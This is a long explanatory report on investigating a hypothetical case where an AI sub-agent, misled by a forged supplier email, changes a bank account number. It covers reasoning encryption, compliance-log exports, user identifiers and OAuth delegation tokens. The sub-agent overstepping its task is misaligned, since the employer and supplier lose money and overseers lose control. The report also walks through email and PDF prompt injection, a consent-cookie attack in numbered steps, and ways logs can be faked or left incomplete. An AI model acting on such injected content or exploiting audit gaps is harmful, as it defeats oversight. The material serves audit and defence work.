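| Readable text | A summary, on request | A summary by a different model; blank by default on newer models | A summary, which may be blank |
| Encrypted copy | On request; otherwise an ID for reasoning that OpenAI stores | With every block of reasoning | With every step of reasoning |
| Which models can use the copy | Not specified | The model that wrote it and certain others | Models of a compatible family and class |

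The encrypted copies complicate the replay test. On Anthropic's newest models, each request that sends earlier reasoning back must pass what Anthropic calls a prefix check. If the developer has changed the instructions, the tools or an earlier message, any reasoning after the change fails the check, and the API may reject the request. Removing the email from the sub-agent's context should be fine, since the saved reasoning comes before it. Narrowing the assistant's instruction is harder, because the reasoning that led the sub-agent to search the mailbox comes after it. The investigator would have to restart the sub-agent's task and supply the saved search results when the model called the search tool. For several models, the encrypted reasoning also works only in the account that produced it or a linked one, so an outside investigator would probably need access to the employer's account.

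Developers can't reliably get around the encryption by asking the model to write its reasoning in the visible reply. Anthropic warns that several of its models may refuse such requests, and these refusals are categorized as "reasoning_extraction".

Some of these models can give developers a progress update, a short note before a tool call about what the model has found and what it will do next. Just before the account change, the sub-agent might have written that the supplier had moved banks and that it was updating the details. That note would state a reason for one particular action, which is close to what an auditor would want. But on most of these models the update is blank unless the developer changes a setting. The readable version is also a summary, and the model may skip the update entirely. Anthropic says its models write fewer updates in long chains of tool calls, where an investigator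 would need them most.

### The case for withholding it

The providers' stated reasons don't specify the danger they want to prevent. OpenAI's guide says only that it restricts access "for safety", and Anthropic says that summaries give the benefits of thinking "while preventing misuse". AWS's *Thinking encryption* suggests developers tell users that Claude's reasoning is sometimes encrypted "for safety reasons".

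A provider might withhold a model's reasoning because competitors could train their own models on it, and the refusal category suggests that Anthropic worries about people extracting it. The reasoning may also contain harmful details that the final answer leaves out. The most important reason for evidence is that if customers read the reasoning, the provider has a motive to train the model to make it presentable, which might make it less informative to the provider's own monitors.

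Anthropic, however, bills customers for the full reasoning whether or not it returns any of it. McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, looked in the session logs that Anthropic's coding agent had saved to disk and found a 600-character signature but no reasoning. He complains that the text Anthropic does return is a summary, not the reasoning itself. An investigator outside the provider can't check that summary against the full reasoning, and neither can anyone else outside it. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but a summary could easily omit a passing remark that new bank details are a common sign of fraud, and Dana's employer would never find out.

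The employer also has to answer for what its agent did, while the company that can read the reasoning may have an interest in showing that its model wasn't at fault. Providers choose whether to withhold the full reasoning. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its thinking in full, and Anthropic switched to summaries with the Claude 4 models.

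The arguments for keeping reasoning text secret by default seem reasonable for millions of ordinary calls. They are much weaker when a customer is investigating a single harmful action, since a provider could release a few pages under a confidentiality agreement without giving competitors much to train on. Still, reasoning text doesn't reliably show what caused an action, so an investigator loses less without it than without the context.

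It also makes sense to save the encrypted copies. Google Cloud says its signatures don't expire, and Anthropic's servers decrypt theirs whenever a customer sends them back in a later call. So a provider might be able to recover the text months later if a contract or a court required it to.

### The person behind an API key

Everyone in Dana's finance department uses the same assistant, which would normally use one API key for all of them, so the key ending 4C1 identifies the application. An investigator who looks up the key's owner will probably find a service account or the developer who set up the key. The employer could give everyone a separate key, but Anthropic mentions performance limits when customers break down costs by many keys. Separate keys for the assistant and the sub-agent would be more practical, and would at least show which of the two made the calls.

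Developers can add an identifier for the end user to each call. OpenAI calls its version the safety identifier, and it replaces an earlier field called "user", according to OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier*. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that developers hash the username or email address, which turns it into a scrambled code that is always the same for the same input. OpenAI then can't read Dana's name from the code, but her employer can hash its staff list in the same way and find the match.

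The identifier is optional, and OpenAI introduced it mainly so that it could block individual users who misbehave. OpenAI's *Safety checks* says that an organisation whose requests repeatedly look dangerous can lose access to a model, usually after seven days, but that OpenAI can block just the individual if the requests include identifiers. It also says the identifier doesn't carry over between APIs or sessions, so the developer's software has to send it every time. If the assistant's software sent it and the sub-agent's didn't, the call that changed the account number would have no user identifier.

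Anthropic's *User Profiles* describes a more elaborate version for companies that resell Claude or build products on it. Such a company can register each of its end customers and send a profile ID with each request. The profile can include details such as a country and a hashed email address, but Anthropic records what the company states without verifying it. OpenAI's identifier has the same weakness, because the developer's software supplies it. If a bug sent Dana's code with a colleague's request, the record would look normal.

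Intermediaries can weaken the link further. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, turns the identifier it receives into a new hash before forwarding it. OpenRouter's *User tracking* warns that requests without an identifier "share a single account-level identity upstream", so one person's misuse can get the whole account blocked. If a request was sent without an identifier, an investigator might be unable to tell from the provider's record whether it came from Dana, one of her colleagues, or another user of OpenRouter's customer.

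Even a correct identifier shows only whose session the software was working in. Dana's identifier would appear on all six calls, including the one that changed the account number.

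## What enterprises can export from their staff's agent sessions

Dana's employer might have used a ready-made agent instead of building one. It could have given its staff Anthropic's Cowork, for example, or let a colleague set up an agent inside ChatGPT. The provider then supplies the agent software as well as the model, and it offers business customers an export of their staff's sessions. These exports contain much more than the usage reports developers get. An investigator could hope to find Dana's request, the supplier's email and the tool call that changed the account number, all linked to a named user.

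### How Anthropic rebuilds a conversation

Anthropic's Compliance API returns transcripts of local and remote sessions, according to a November 2026 copy of Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*. Local sessions run on a staff member's machine. They include Cowork in the desktop app, the programming agent Claude Code, a browser extension, and add-ins for Microsoft's and Google's office applications. Remote sessions mostly run in Anthropic's cloud. They include Cowork tasks started from the web or a phone, and sessions of Claude Tag, an agent that staff call by mentioning it in Slack.

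Anthropic captures a local session by saving each model call as it arrives at its servers, without installing anything on the machine. The export then joins the saved calls into one conversation. The transcript therefore contains only what the agent software sent to Claude and what Claude sent back. It wouldn't show whether Dana corrected the number by hand a minute later, or include any file that the software opened but didn't send to Claude.

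The times in a transcript can also mislead, because every message that Anthropic recovers from one model call carries the time of that call. The tool call that changed Harlow Paper's account would carry the time of the model call in which Claude wrote it, and its result would carry the time of the next model call, when the software passed the result back. In Anthropic's example, a request to read a file and the file's contents are 27 seconds apart, and the transcript doesn't show when within those 27 seconds the software read the file.

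### What Anthropic leaves out

The export keeps prompts, replies, tool calls and the text of tool results, and it doesn't mask passwords or personal data in them. From local sessions, Anthropic removes:

- Claude's reasoning text, in every case;
- the system prompt (the standing instructions that the software sends with each call), leaving only a marker;
- the definitions of the available tools and the configuration of the connectors;
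- images, PDFs and other non-text material, leaving placeholders;
- the results of some of Anthropic's own tools, such as web search, though the search query stays.

Anthropic also withholds reasoning text from developers, so its absence here is expected. The other gaps are a bigger problem for the replay test, which needs everything the model received. Without the system prompt, an investigator can't check whether the agent was told to work without interrupting the user or to flag any change to bank details. Without the tool definitions, the investigator can't see what else the sub-agent could have done. The decision to change the number would look worse if one of its tools could have sent the invoice to a manager for review.

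The placeholders could easily replace the most important document. Suppliers often put formal notices in PDFs, and Netwrix's hypothetical attack on NetSuite hides its instructions in a PDF invoice. If the agent software passed such a file to Claude as a PDF, the transcript would show only a placeholder for it, but the transcript would include the text if the software had extracted it and sent that instead.

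The export also shortens long text. By default, it returns only the first 10,000 bytes, or about 1,600 words of English, of each tool input and each text entry in a tool result. A mailbox search that returned a dozen emails could run well past that limit, and the notice from Harlow Paper might come after the cut. The export flags shortened text, so an investigator can easily fix this by requesting up to about a megabyte. But a company that copies transcripts into its own archive with the default setting may find years later that it kept only the beginning of each long search result.

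The export can also obscure who gave an instruction. Claude Code can read standing instructions from a project file, and these appear in the transcript as ordinary messages from the user. So do many "skills", which are packaged instructions for a particular kind of task. Suppose a colleague had written a skill for overdue invoices that included the line "update supplier details where they are out of date". In the export, that line could look like something Dana typed. An investigator would have to find the original skill, or ask Dana, to learn that she hadn't typed it.

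Anthropic says that transcripts of remote sessions omit reasoning text, images and other non-text file contents. It doesn't say whether they include the system prompt. Its sample remote transcript also lacks two fields that local transcripts have, one for the exact model that wrote each reply and one for where the text came from.

### Messages that Claude may not have written

The "provenance" field records where text came from, which matters because the agent software sends the conversation history with each call and can change it. Someone who controls the machine could insert a fake reply in which Claude says that Dana confirmed the new account number by phone. Claude would then continue as if Dana had confirmed it.

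Anthropic checks for this by comparing the replies in the history with the replies it captured. If it finds no match, the transcript labels the message "client_asserted", which means the software submitted it as Claude's but Anthropic can't verify that Claude wrote it. The label doesn't prove tampering. For example, if an administrator turned on the Compliance API halfway through a conversation, Anthropic would probably have no captured copy of the earlier replies. But an investigator who finds a message with this label just before a harmful action should treat the message as unverified and look for other evidence of it.

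Most messages have an empty provenance field, which means that Anthropic captured and verified the content. The supplier's email reached Claude as a tool result from the software, so Anthropic can confirm only that the software sent this text. Someone would have to check the mailbox to confirm that the email existed.

The label "content_unavailable" means that Anthropic can't or won't return a message, and it comes with a reason. The user may have cancelled the request before the reply finished, the message may have been too large, or the retention period may have ended. The vaguest reason is "not_captured". Anthropic warns that this doesn't prove that no record exists, because it gives the same reason for content withheld under its own data-handling policies. The last label, "synthetic_marker", identifies notes that the export adds, such as the one in place of the system prompt.

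The export adds one of these markers when the software has compacted the conversation. On long tasks, agents replace earlier messages with a summary so that the conversation fits in the model's context. An error in that summary can cause a wrong action. For example, if it shortened "the supplier says it has moved banks" to "the supplier has moved banks", the sub-agent would act on text that no longer showed this was only the supplier's claim. The transcript normally continues with the new text, but if the company has set a limited retention period and the new text includes replies attributed to Claude, the export withholds the new text up to the last of those replies. An investigator could then see the original conversation and the harmful action without the text that connected them.

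### OpenAI's Codex log

OpenAI's equivalent is the Compliance Logs Platform, which it launched in December 2025, according to OpenAI's *New tools for ChatGPT Enterprise*. ChatGPT Enterprise customers download its log files and load them into their own security or legal software. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*, in a copy from November 2026, describes the logs as append-only, meaning that OpenAI adds entries without rewriting old ones. This makes them better evidence than a transcript that Anthropic reconstructs on request, which can change when an administrator changes the retention setting. But OpenAI keeps the logs for only 30 days, so customers have to download them continuously.

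The most detailed public list of the fields in OpenAI's logs comes from Elastic, a log-search software company that has built a connection to OpenAI's platform. Its September 2026 documentation covers eight types of log, including one for OpenAI's coding agent Codex and one for custom agents. Elastic renames some fields to fit its own system, so its list isn't a complete guide to what OpenAI supplies. Customers can check important fields against OpenAI's Admin API reference, which OpenAI says is public.

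The Codex log has fields for the user's prompt, the model's response, the input and result of each tool call, and identifiers for the session, turn and call. It also has fields for the reasoning effort setting, such as low or medium, and the number of reasoning tokens, but Elastic lists no field for the reasoning text. OpenAI's *Governance*, a guide for companies that use Codex, lists prompts, responses, identifiers, token usage and related details among the data customers can export, but a June 2026 copy doesn't mention reasoning.

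A sample entry in Elastic's documentation includes Codex's response that it has refactored one file and split up a view. The entry also lists 600 reasoning tokens, which would be several hundred words, but contains none of the reasoning text.

The employer can still use the count to decide whether to ask OpenAI for the reasoning text. If the count were zero for the step that changed Harlow Paper's account, there would be no text to request. If it were 600, the model would have generated a fairly long passage just before or around the action, and the employer could ask whether a copy survived. To replay the step, the employer would also need the effort setting.

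The Codex log can also contain a decision, such as "approved" or "denied", on a tool call that Codex suggests. In Dana's case, such an entry would be much stronger evidence of authority than her general permission to edit suppliers, because it would concern one particular change. But Elastic's description doesn't specify whether a person made the decision or a policy approved the call automatically. OpenAI's workspace audit log may help clarify this, since it records changes that administrators make to Codex's policies.

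### Custom agents in ChatGPT

Dana's assistant would more likely appear in the log for custom agents, which OpenAI calls workspace agents. Staff can build these inside ChatGPT, connect them to other applications and share them with colleagues. The log covers how an agent was built as well as its runs, so it can contain rules that someone set long before Dana asked about the invoice.

One field can hold a snapshot of the agent's system prompt, which Anthropic removes from local transcripts. Others record the agent's version, the tools its builder allowed for each connector, and whether users must approve its actions. In Elastic's sample, a user named Alice Martin publishes a sales agent that can read from Salesforce, with user approvals set to "never". If Dana's employer found the same setting on the accounting connector, that would explain why nobody asked Dana before the number changed,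 and the entry would also show who published the agent with that setting.

The 30-day limit is a particular problem for these settings. A builder might publish the invoice agent in March and not change it again, and Dana might use it in October. The entry for her run would be available, but the entry containing the prompt and approval setting would have expired in April unless the employer had downloaded it. An employer that starts collecting logs only after an incident would probably have no record of the settings that governed the run.

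The log can include the agent's messages during a run, which Elastic describes as "displayable agent-authored message text". If the agent stated a rationale, an investigator would find it there. Elastic lists a reasoning effort setting for the agent's model but no reasoning text.

The record of what the agent did has little detail. For a call to a connector, Elastic's list includes the connector, the action's name and whether it succeeded, but no field for the values sent. The entry might therefore show that the agent updated a supplier without showing the new account number. OpenAI's separate app log has fields for a connected application's full input and output. In the sample, Alice asks for Slack messages in one channel after a certain date, and the log records the exact search. Elastic doesn't specify whether that log also covers calls by custom agents. If it does, an investigator could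 use the conversation identifier to match entries in the two logs. This might not work for an agent that runs on a schedule, because the custom-agent log is only guaranteed to include a conversation identifier for runs that someone starts in ChatGPT.

### Work outside the exports

Both companies' exports depend on how staff sign in. Anthropic captures local sessions only after an administrator has enabled the Compliance API, and only while users are signed in with their company's Claude Enterprise account. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* says only the organisation's Primary Owner can enable it. Sessions that ended before the API was enabled don't appear.

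Several kinds of work stay outside the export even after that:

- Claude Code sessions in which the user signs in with a developer's API key, or reaches Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry;
- Claude Code sessions in the cloud, including scheduled ones;
- local sessions under zero data retention;
- for customers with special settings for US health data, local sessions in anything except Cowork and Claude Code;
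- remote sessions that someone has deleted.

When an investigator requests a particular local session, Anthropic's server gives the same "not found" reply whether the session never existed, has expired, fell under zero data retention, or belongs to a part of the company that the investigator's key doesn't cover. The reply therefore doesn't show that no session took place.

OpenAI's exports seem to have a similar gap. According to *Codex CLI Governance APIs* (Vaughan, 2026), a personal blog post, they leave out Codex sessions in which the user signs in with an API key, which could include automated jobs that build and test software. The custom-agent and Codex logs both list API keys as a possible type of actor, which may be evidence against this, though a key could appear there for some other action. OpenAI's own practice fits Vaughan's account. According to *Running Codex safely*, the company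 makes its staff sign in to Codex through its ChatGPT workspace, partly so that their activity is available in the compliance logs.

Requiring staff to sign in through the company account seems like the right policy for any company that relies on these exports. Otherwise a programmer can switch to an API key, perhaps only because it is easier to set up, and their sessions will no longer appear in the exports. The employer would then have only the usage reports and whatever its own software had saved.

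### Who started the run

Anthropic attributes each ordinary local session to one user, whose identity it describes as verified, and includes the user's email address if the account still exists. If Dana used Cowork on her laptop, the session would be attributed to her. This is good evidence that someone signed in as Dana started the task, but it doesn't separate what she asked for from what the agent added.

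Each remote session belongs to either a user or an agent, never both. If Dana starts a Cowork task from her phone, she is the owner. When a scheduled Cowork task checks for overdue invoices every morning, the agent is the owner and the user field is empty. A separate field, "started_by_user", can name the person who started the run. Anthropic warns that this field can be empty for Claude Tag sessions, so the record of an agent's session in Slack may not show who started it.

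An investigator could easily miss these sessions by searching only for Dana's user ID, because that search matches a session's owner, and an agent owns these. The scheduled run that changed the account number wouldn't appear, even if the record named Dana as the person who started it. To find it, the investigator has to list all the company's remote sessions for that period and check who started each one.

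A second problem with the transcripts is that the "started_by_user" field is always empty in the downloaded transcript of a remote conversation. The real value appears only in the list of sessions. A company that archived the transcripts but not the list would lose the best evidence of who started each agent-owned run. It would also struggle to explain why a run happened when it did, since no field contains the task's name or schedule.

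Claude Tag does better in one respect, because in sessions that an agent owns, the transcript can identify who sent each message, where Anthropic can attribute it. If Dana asked the agent in Slack to deal with the invoice and a colleague told it to fix the bank details too, the export could show that the second instruction came from the colleague. Investigators need to make that distinction, and they can't if the export names only one owner for the whole session.

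OpenAI's custom-agent log divides up the question further. An entry's actor can be a person or an agent. For an agent, there is a field for the type of principal that delegated the run, where a principal is any person, service or agent that the system can identify. Other fields cover what set the run off:

- the initiator, with a user ID when one is available;
- the message that started the run, if someone started it in ChatGPT;
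- the schedule, if it ran on one;
- the webhook or connector, if another application triggered it.

If Dana started the run herself, this part of the log could contain her identity and her exact words, which is close to a record of what she authorised. If a new email in the shared mailbox triggered the agent, the log could show that too, and nobody would need to ask Dana why she gave the instruction. A trigger can also have its own instructions, which would then matter more than anything Dana said.

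The log may help show whose access the agent used. A shared agent could reach the accounting system through Dana's login or through the login of the colleague who built it. Elastic lists an identifier for the link between an agent and a connected application. OpenAI's application authentication log also includes a link identifier, along with the person who created or removed the link. If these are the same identifier, as their descriptions suggest, an investigator could trace it from the agent's settings to the person whose account the agent used. That person might have created the link a year earlier, so the employer would have to download this entry too before it expired.

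Elastic's list includes the delegator's type but no name or ID. Elastic moves other identities into general fields, so OpenAI's original log may well contain more. An investigator should probably look up the delegator field first in OpenAI's reference, because knowing that Dana delegated the run is much more useful than knowing only that "a user" did.

### Telling the assistant from its sub-agent

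Neither company's documented fields would make the assistant's order to the sub-agent easy to trace.

Anthropic's session records have no field for a parent session or a sub-agent. In newer versions of Claude Science, a research application, work that the agent delegates can appear as a separate session, but the fields Anthropic describes don't link that session to the conversation it came from.

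In Cowork or Claude Code, the sub-agent's calls might appear in the same transcript as the assistant's if the software gives both the same session identifier, but no label would distinguish them. Worse, the assistant's order to the sub-agent could appear as a user message in Dana's session, as though she had written it. Transcripts have only two roles, user and assistant, and an agent that starts another agent normally sends its order in the user's role.

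An investigator could often tell from the text whether a person or a model wrote a "user" message. The assistant would start the sub-agent through a tool call whose input contains the order, so if a "user" message repeats the same words a moment later, a model wrote them. The style might also be a clue, since few clerks write to their software in numbered steps. But someone has to know to check, and an automated report that counts every user message as an instruction from the user would attribute the model's orders to the user.

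For OpenAI, Elastic lists identifiers for an agent's runtime and task, and a run identifier that later entries from the same run share. These should be enough to tell two runs apart, but the list has no field for the parent run. If the log can identify another agent as the delegator of the sub-agent's run, an investigator could trace the delegations back to Dana one step at a time. If the delegator is always the person at the top, the log would connect the sub-agent to Dana but leave out the assistant that wrote the order. The Codex log has identifiers for sessions, turns and calls, but Elastic lists none for a sub-agent.

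So the exports are likely to omit the intermediate agents. This hardly matters for a simple task, but it matters a lot in the invoice case, because the invented replay results suggested that the assistant's broad wording was one of the main reasons for the change, and Dana never saw that wording.

### A comparison of the exports

A company whose staff use Google's agents, through Google Workspace or Gemini Enterprise, can't assume that Google's exports have the same fields or gaps as Anthropic's and OpenAI's. It could find out by running a test, which would also settle some of the open questions about those two providers. Someone creates a dummy supplier in a test account, sends a notice of new bank details, and gives the agent Dana's instruction. An administrator then downloads every log the product offers and checks whether they contain the notice, the new number, the order to the sub-agent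 and the name of the person who started the run. The test should include a scheduled run, since its logs are the most likely to omit that name.

The table compares the documented exports, using Anthropic's documentation from November 2026 and Elastic's list of OpenAI's fields from September 2026.

| | Anthropic, local sessions | Anthropic, remote sessions | OpenAI, Codex log | OpenAI, custom-agent log |
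|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | User messages, mixed with project files and skills | User messages, sometimes with the sender | Prompt text | Message that started the run, if any; trigger instructions |
| Context | Text of tool results; no system prompt, tool definitions or images | Text of tool results; no images or other non-text content; system prompt not mentioned | Tool results; no system prompt listed | Snapshot of the agent's prompt; connector results not listed |
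| Stated rationale | Claude's visible replies | Claude's visible replies | Response text | Displayable messages |
| Reasoning text | Never | Never | None listed; token count and effort setting | None listed; effort setting |
| Tool calls | Inputs and text results, cut at 10,000 bytes by default | Same as local | Inputs, results and approval decisions | Connector, action and status; approval settings |
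| Initiator | Signed-in user | Owner, or the person who started an agent's run, if recorded | Signed-in user or API key | Initiator, type of delegator, and trigger |
| Intermediate agents | No field | ID of an agent that owns the session; no parent session | None listed | Runtime, task and run IDs; no parent run listed |

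## What a delegation path is and how access tokens carry or lose it

The exports from Anthropic and OpenAI can often link a run to Dana, but they are likely to omit the assistant that gave the sub-agent its order. An investigator could look for the assistant in the access tokens, since the accounting system checks a token before it lets software change anything. The investigator is looking for the delegation path, the chain of grants from the person who started a task, through each agent and service, to the final action.

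A complete path would record, for every hop, who granted authority, to whom, for what task, within what limits and until when. For the change to Harlow Paper's account, it might look like this:

| Granted by | To | Task | Limits | Until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The employer | Dana | A clerk's normal work | Her role, which includes editing suppliers | She changes jobs |
| Dana | Assistant | Deal with the overdue invoice from Harlow Paper | None stated | Presumably, the invoice is ready to pay |
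| Assistant | Sub-agent | Search the mailbox and clear up whatever is holding up payment | None stated | The sub-agent reports back |
| Sub-agent | Accounting connector | Replace the account number | One field of one supplier | The call finishes |

Neither Dana nor the assistant stated any limits. A complete record would show this, so an investigator could see that Dana neither permitted nor ruled out a change to the bank details. The record would also show any step in the delegation at which authority grew. According to O'Reilly's article on delegation, an agent should always give its sub-agent fewer permissions than it has, but almost no current tools enforce this by default.

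In practice, delegation paths can also branch and merge. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on how agents get permission to act. It concludes that few documented deployments can reliably trace every consequential action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and let the person contest it afterwards.

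### Able, allowed and asked

Suppose the company's handbook requires a second employee to confirm any new bank details by phone, but the accounting system doesn't enforce this. The system accepted the sub-agent's request to change the number, even though the handbook didn't allow the change without that confirmation. Dana had asked only for someone to deal with the invoice.

Whether an agent could make a change, whether it was allowed to and whether anyone asked it to are separate questions, and their answers can differ in other ways too. If Dana's manager had told the assistant to skip the phone call and update the number, the handbook would still have forbidden the requested change. If the handbook had no such rule, the sub-agent might have been allowed to make a change that nobody asked for.

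A successful entry in the accounting log proves only that the sub-agent was able to make the change. A token shows what the company allowed only to the extent that someone turned the company's rules into permissions, and nobody had done that with the rule about phone calls. The evidence of what Dana asked for is mostly in the conversation.

### Two tokens for the same change

OAuth, the family of standards behind many access tokens, has had a way to record delegation since January 2020. That month, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693) by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues. It describes how software can give one token to an authorization server, the part of an identity provider that issues tokens, and get back another for use with a different service.

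In impersonation, the new token identifies only Dana, so the receiving service can't tell the sub-agent from Dana. In delegation, the token identifies Dana as the person with the authority and the sub-agent as the one using that authority. An agent can also act under its own identity, with a token that doesn't mention Dana. That makes sense for a nightly search for duplicate invoices, which isn't any one person's task, but if a person did start the task, the record leaves them out.

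To get a delegation token, the sub-agent's software normally sends the authorization server two tokens. The subject token represents Dana, and the actor token proves the sub-agent's own identity. If the subject token already lists the assistant as acting for Dana, the server can keep the assistant's name and put the sub-agent's around it. The contents of the resulting token might be:

```
{
  "iss": "company-identity-provider",
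  "aud": "accounting-connector",
  "exp": 1791364740,
  "scope": "suppliers.read suppliers.write",
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "sub-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "assistant"
    }
  }
}
```

Each line is a claim. The issuer is "iss", the service that should accept the token is "aud", and "scope" lists the permissions. The expiry time, "exp", is in seconds since the start of 1970 and here is equivalent to 09:19, five minutes after the change. The subject, "sub", is Dana. The "act" claim identifies the actor. The outermost actor is the current one, so the sub-agent is using the token and the assistant was the previous actor.

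An impersonating design would send this instead:

```
{
  "iss": "company-identity-provider",
  "aud": "accounting-connector",
  "exp": 1791364740,
  "scope": "suppliers.read suppliers.write",
  "sub": "dana"
}
```

Both tokens would let the sub-agent change the account number, but a connector that received the second couldn't log that an agent was involved. The authorization server determines which kind to issue. Dana's original token can include a "may_act" claim, which identifies who may act for her, and the server can check this claim before exchanging the token.

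Even the first token records much less than the complete path. It has no field for the task. It also has only one set of limits and one expiry time, because under the RFC the "act" claim only identifies actors. If the assistant's own authority had covered only reading supplier records, or had expired at nine o'clock, the token would not show it.

### Earlier actors are for information only

The RFC's rule about the nested names matters a lot for logs. A service that receives the token must base its access decision only on the main claims and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as "informational only".

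The effect appears one hop later, when the connector calls the accounting system. The connector should exchange the sub-agent's token for a new one, which makes the connector the current actor and both agents earlier actors. A company that wanted to stop agents from changing bank details could enforce this at the connector, where the sub-agent is still the current actor, but couldn't enforce it in the accounting system by looking for an agent among the earlier actors.

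A service that can't use the earlier actors has little reason to save them. The accounting system could follow the RFC and still log only that Dana made the change through the connector. Tokens often expire within minutes, so an investigator is unlikely to find a usable copy a month later. An employer that wants its agents' names in the audit trail should have each service copy the whole "act" claim into its log when the call arrives.

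The nested names are also weaker evidence than they look, because the RFC doesn't require each actor to sign its own step. The list shows only what the authorization server recorded. A server that wrongly combined tokens from two unrelated tasks could produce a plausible chain of events that never happened. The RFC also doesn't specify how to record the same agent exchanging tokens twice. Some servers list the agent twice, which an investigator could mistake for a hand-off between two agents.

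An exchange also creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If the company cancels Dana's token, the sub-agent's token may keep working until it expires. The authorization server's record of each exchange would therefore be very useful, since it could show which token came from which.

### Where the path breaks

Many companies' agents don't use token exchange at all, and there are several common ways to lose the path.

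Shared service accounts lose the most information about the delegation path. If every agent in the finance department logs in as "finance-automation", the token doesn't identify Dana. According to O'Reilly's article, three agents that share such an account also look identical in the logs. The investigator would know that some finance agent changed the number, but would need the agent software's own records to find out which one and for whom.

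Sub-agents can also share a credential that does identify Dana. The assistant can start a sub-agent more easily by giving it a copy of the assistant's own token. The log would then name Dana and the assistant, even though the sub-agent called the accounting system. In one respect this is worse than a missing name, because the entry looks complete but is wrong.

When an application uses a stored user token, the log can correctly name the user even though they weren't present. Applications often hold a refresh token, which lets them get new access tokens without asking the user to log in again. Under the RFC, an authorization server can issue one when software needs access while the user is away. If Dana's name appears in the accounting log at three in the morning, the investigator should check for a stored token before asking her about the activity.

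Scheduled runs are harder to trace because there may have been no login. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), a draft standard, would let a scheduled job request a token either in its own name or by impersonating "a specific user chosen based on information accessible to the workload". A job that checks for overdue invoices every morning could look up who handles Harlow Paper, find Dana, and obtain a token with her as its subject without her logging in. The service that issues the token would have to authenticate the job and check that it is allowed to do this. A required field called "req_wl" would identify the software that requested the token. An employer should save this field, because it may be the only sign in the token that a scheduled job started the work.

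Finally, a connector can pass along a token it was never meant to use. Suppose the sub-agent sends a token intended for the accounting system, and the connector forwards it without checking. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance, in a November 2026 copy, calls this token passthrough and lists "Accountability and Audit Trail Issues" among its risks. If the connector can't read the token, it can't identify the agent software calling it. The accounting system's log may show the request coming from a different source under a different identity, rather than from the connector that forwarded it. Both problems make an incident harder to investigate.

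The guidance forbids connectors to accept tokens that weren't issued for them, and the Model Context Protocol's July 2026 specification requires them to check. This has been difficult in practice. According to *MCP's Identity Crisis* (2025), a developer's blog post, the June 2025 specification gave connectors no standard way to authenticate to the service behind them, and even official connectors couldn't follow the advice. A developer might well respond by giving the connector its own account, but that also breaks the delegation path. *Why MCP security is different*, a security consultant's blog post, warns that a connector with its own broad privileges may act without identifying the user who made the request. Token exchange would solve this where the service behind the connector accepts the new tokens.

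### The confused deputy

Even if the employer avoids all these mistakes, a thief can redirect the payment with an email. Every token may be genuine, unexpired and meant for the right service, Dana's role may permit the change, and the list of actors may be accurate. The thief has no access to the accounting system, but the sub-agent does, and it enters the number from the email.

This is a confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Each service in the chain would be right to accept its token, even though nobody with authority over the company's money chose that account number.

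The tokens record where the sub-agent's authority came from, but the thief supplied the content it acted on, so checking the tokens more carefully wouldn't help. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping two maps, one of who delegated authority to whom and one of where each piece of information came from, and consulting both at each tool call. The mailbox belongs on both maps, because Dana's employer can control which agents may read it, but almost anyone can send an email to it. For Dana's invoice, this could mean a policy that text from outside the company can't supply a new account number without confirmation.

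The Model Context Protocol's guidance describes a confused deputy that doesn't depend on a model misreading anything. Some connectors use one fixed ID for all their dealings with an outside service. The attack then works like this:

1. Dana approves the connector, and the outside service saves a cookie in her browser to remember her consent.
2. An attacker registers a new piece of software with the connector and sends Dana a link.
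3. When Dana clicks the link, the outside service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen.
4. The connector sends an authorization code to the attacker, who exchanges it for access under Dana's name.

The outside service's record of Dana's consent is accurate, but she never agreed to the attacker's software. The guidance requires connectors to get separate consent for each piece of software, and to show the user its name and the permissions it requests. An investigator who finds a consent record should therefore check which software it covers.

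Narrower permissions limit the damage. If the sub-agent's token had allowed it only to read supplier records, it couldn't have changed them in response to the forged email. But some agents have to update bank details as part of their job, and a token that lets them do so also lets them enter the wrong account number.

### Which parts are standards

Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF. A working group may then adopt it, but the draft needs approval from a steering group, the IESG, before it can become a standard. It is worth checking how far a proposal has got before relying on it, because there are a great many of them. DeCock (2026), in *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL*, cites a count of more than 70 individual drafts for the OAuth working group alone. (DeCock works for Duende, which sells identity software.)

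After token exchange itself, the most advanced work is identity chaining, which covers requests that pass from one organisation's systems to another's. Dana's case would involve this if an outside company ran the accounting system. Under *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026), the agent's software would exchange its token for a grant addressed to the accounting company's authorization server, then present the grant there to get an access token for the accounting system. The paper advises against having that server issue refresh tokens too, since these could keep working after Dana had logged out or lost her access at work.

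Dana's identity, or a username that stands for her, should reach the second organisation, because that organisation must refuse the request if it can't identify the subject. But either organisation's server may add, change or remove other claims, often for good reasons such as privacy. DeCock is therefore too optimistic in writing that the second organisation knows who originally authorised the request and what they were allowed to do. The employer could remove both agents' names before the request left the company and still follow the specification. It would then need its own record of what it removed.

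Transaction tokens work inside a single organisation. Tulshibagwale and colleagues describe a token that lasts minutes at most and that each service passes on unchanged. It includes a unique transaction ID and a scope that should express the purpose as narrowly as possible. It can also include fixed details of the transaction, for example that it is an order to buy 100 Microsoft shares. For Dana's invoice, the details could be the supplier's name and the new account number.

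That would be close to a record of authority for one particular change, but much depends on when the token service issues the token. If the service issues it when Dana makes her request, no agent has found the new number yet, so the token can't include it. If the service issues it just before the change, the number comes from the sub-agent, which took it from the email. Transaction tokens suit a share order better, because the customer specifies the details at the start.

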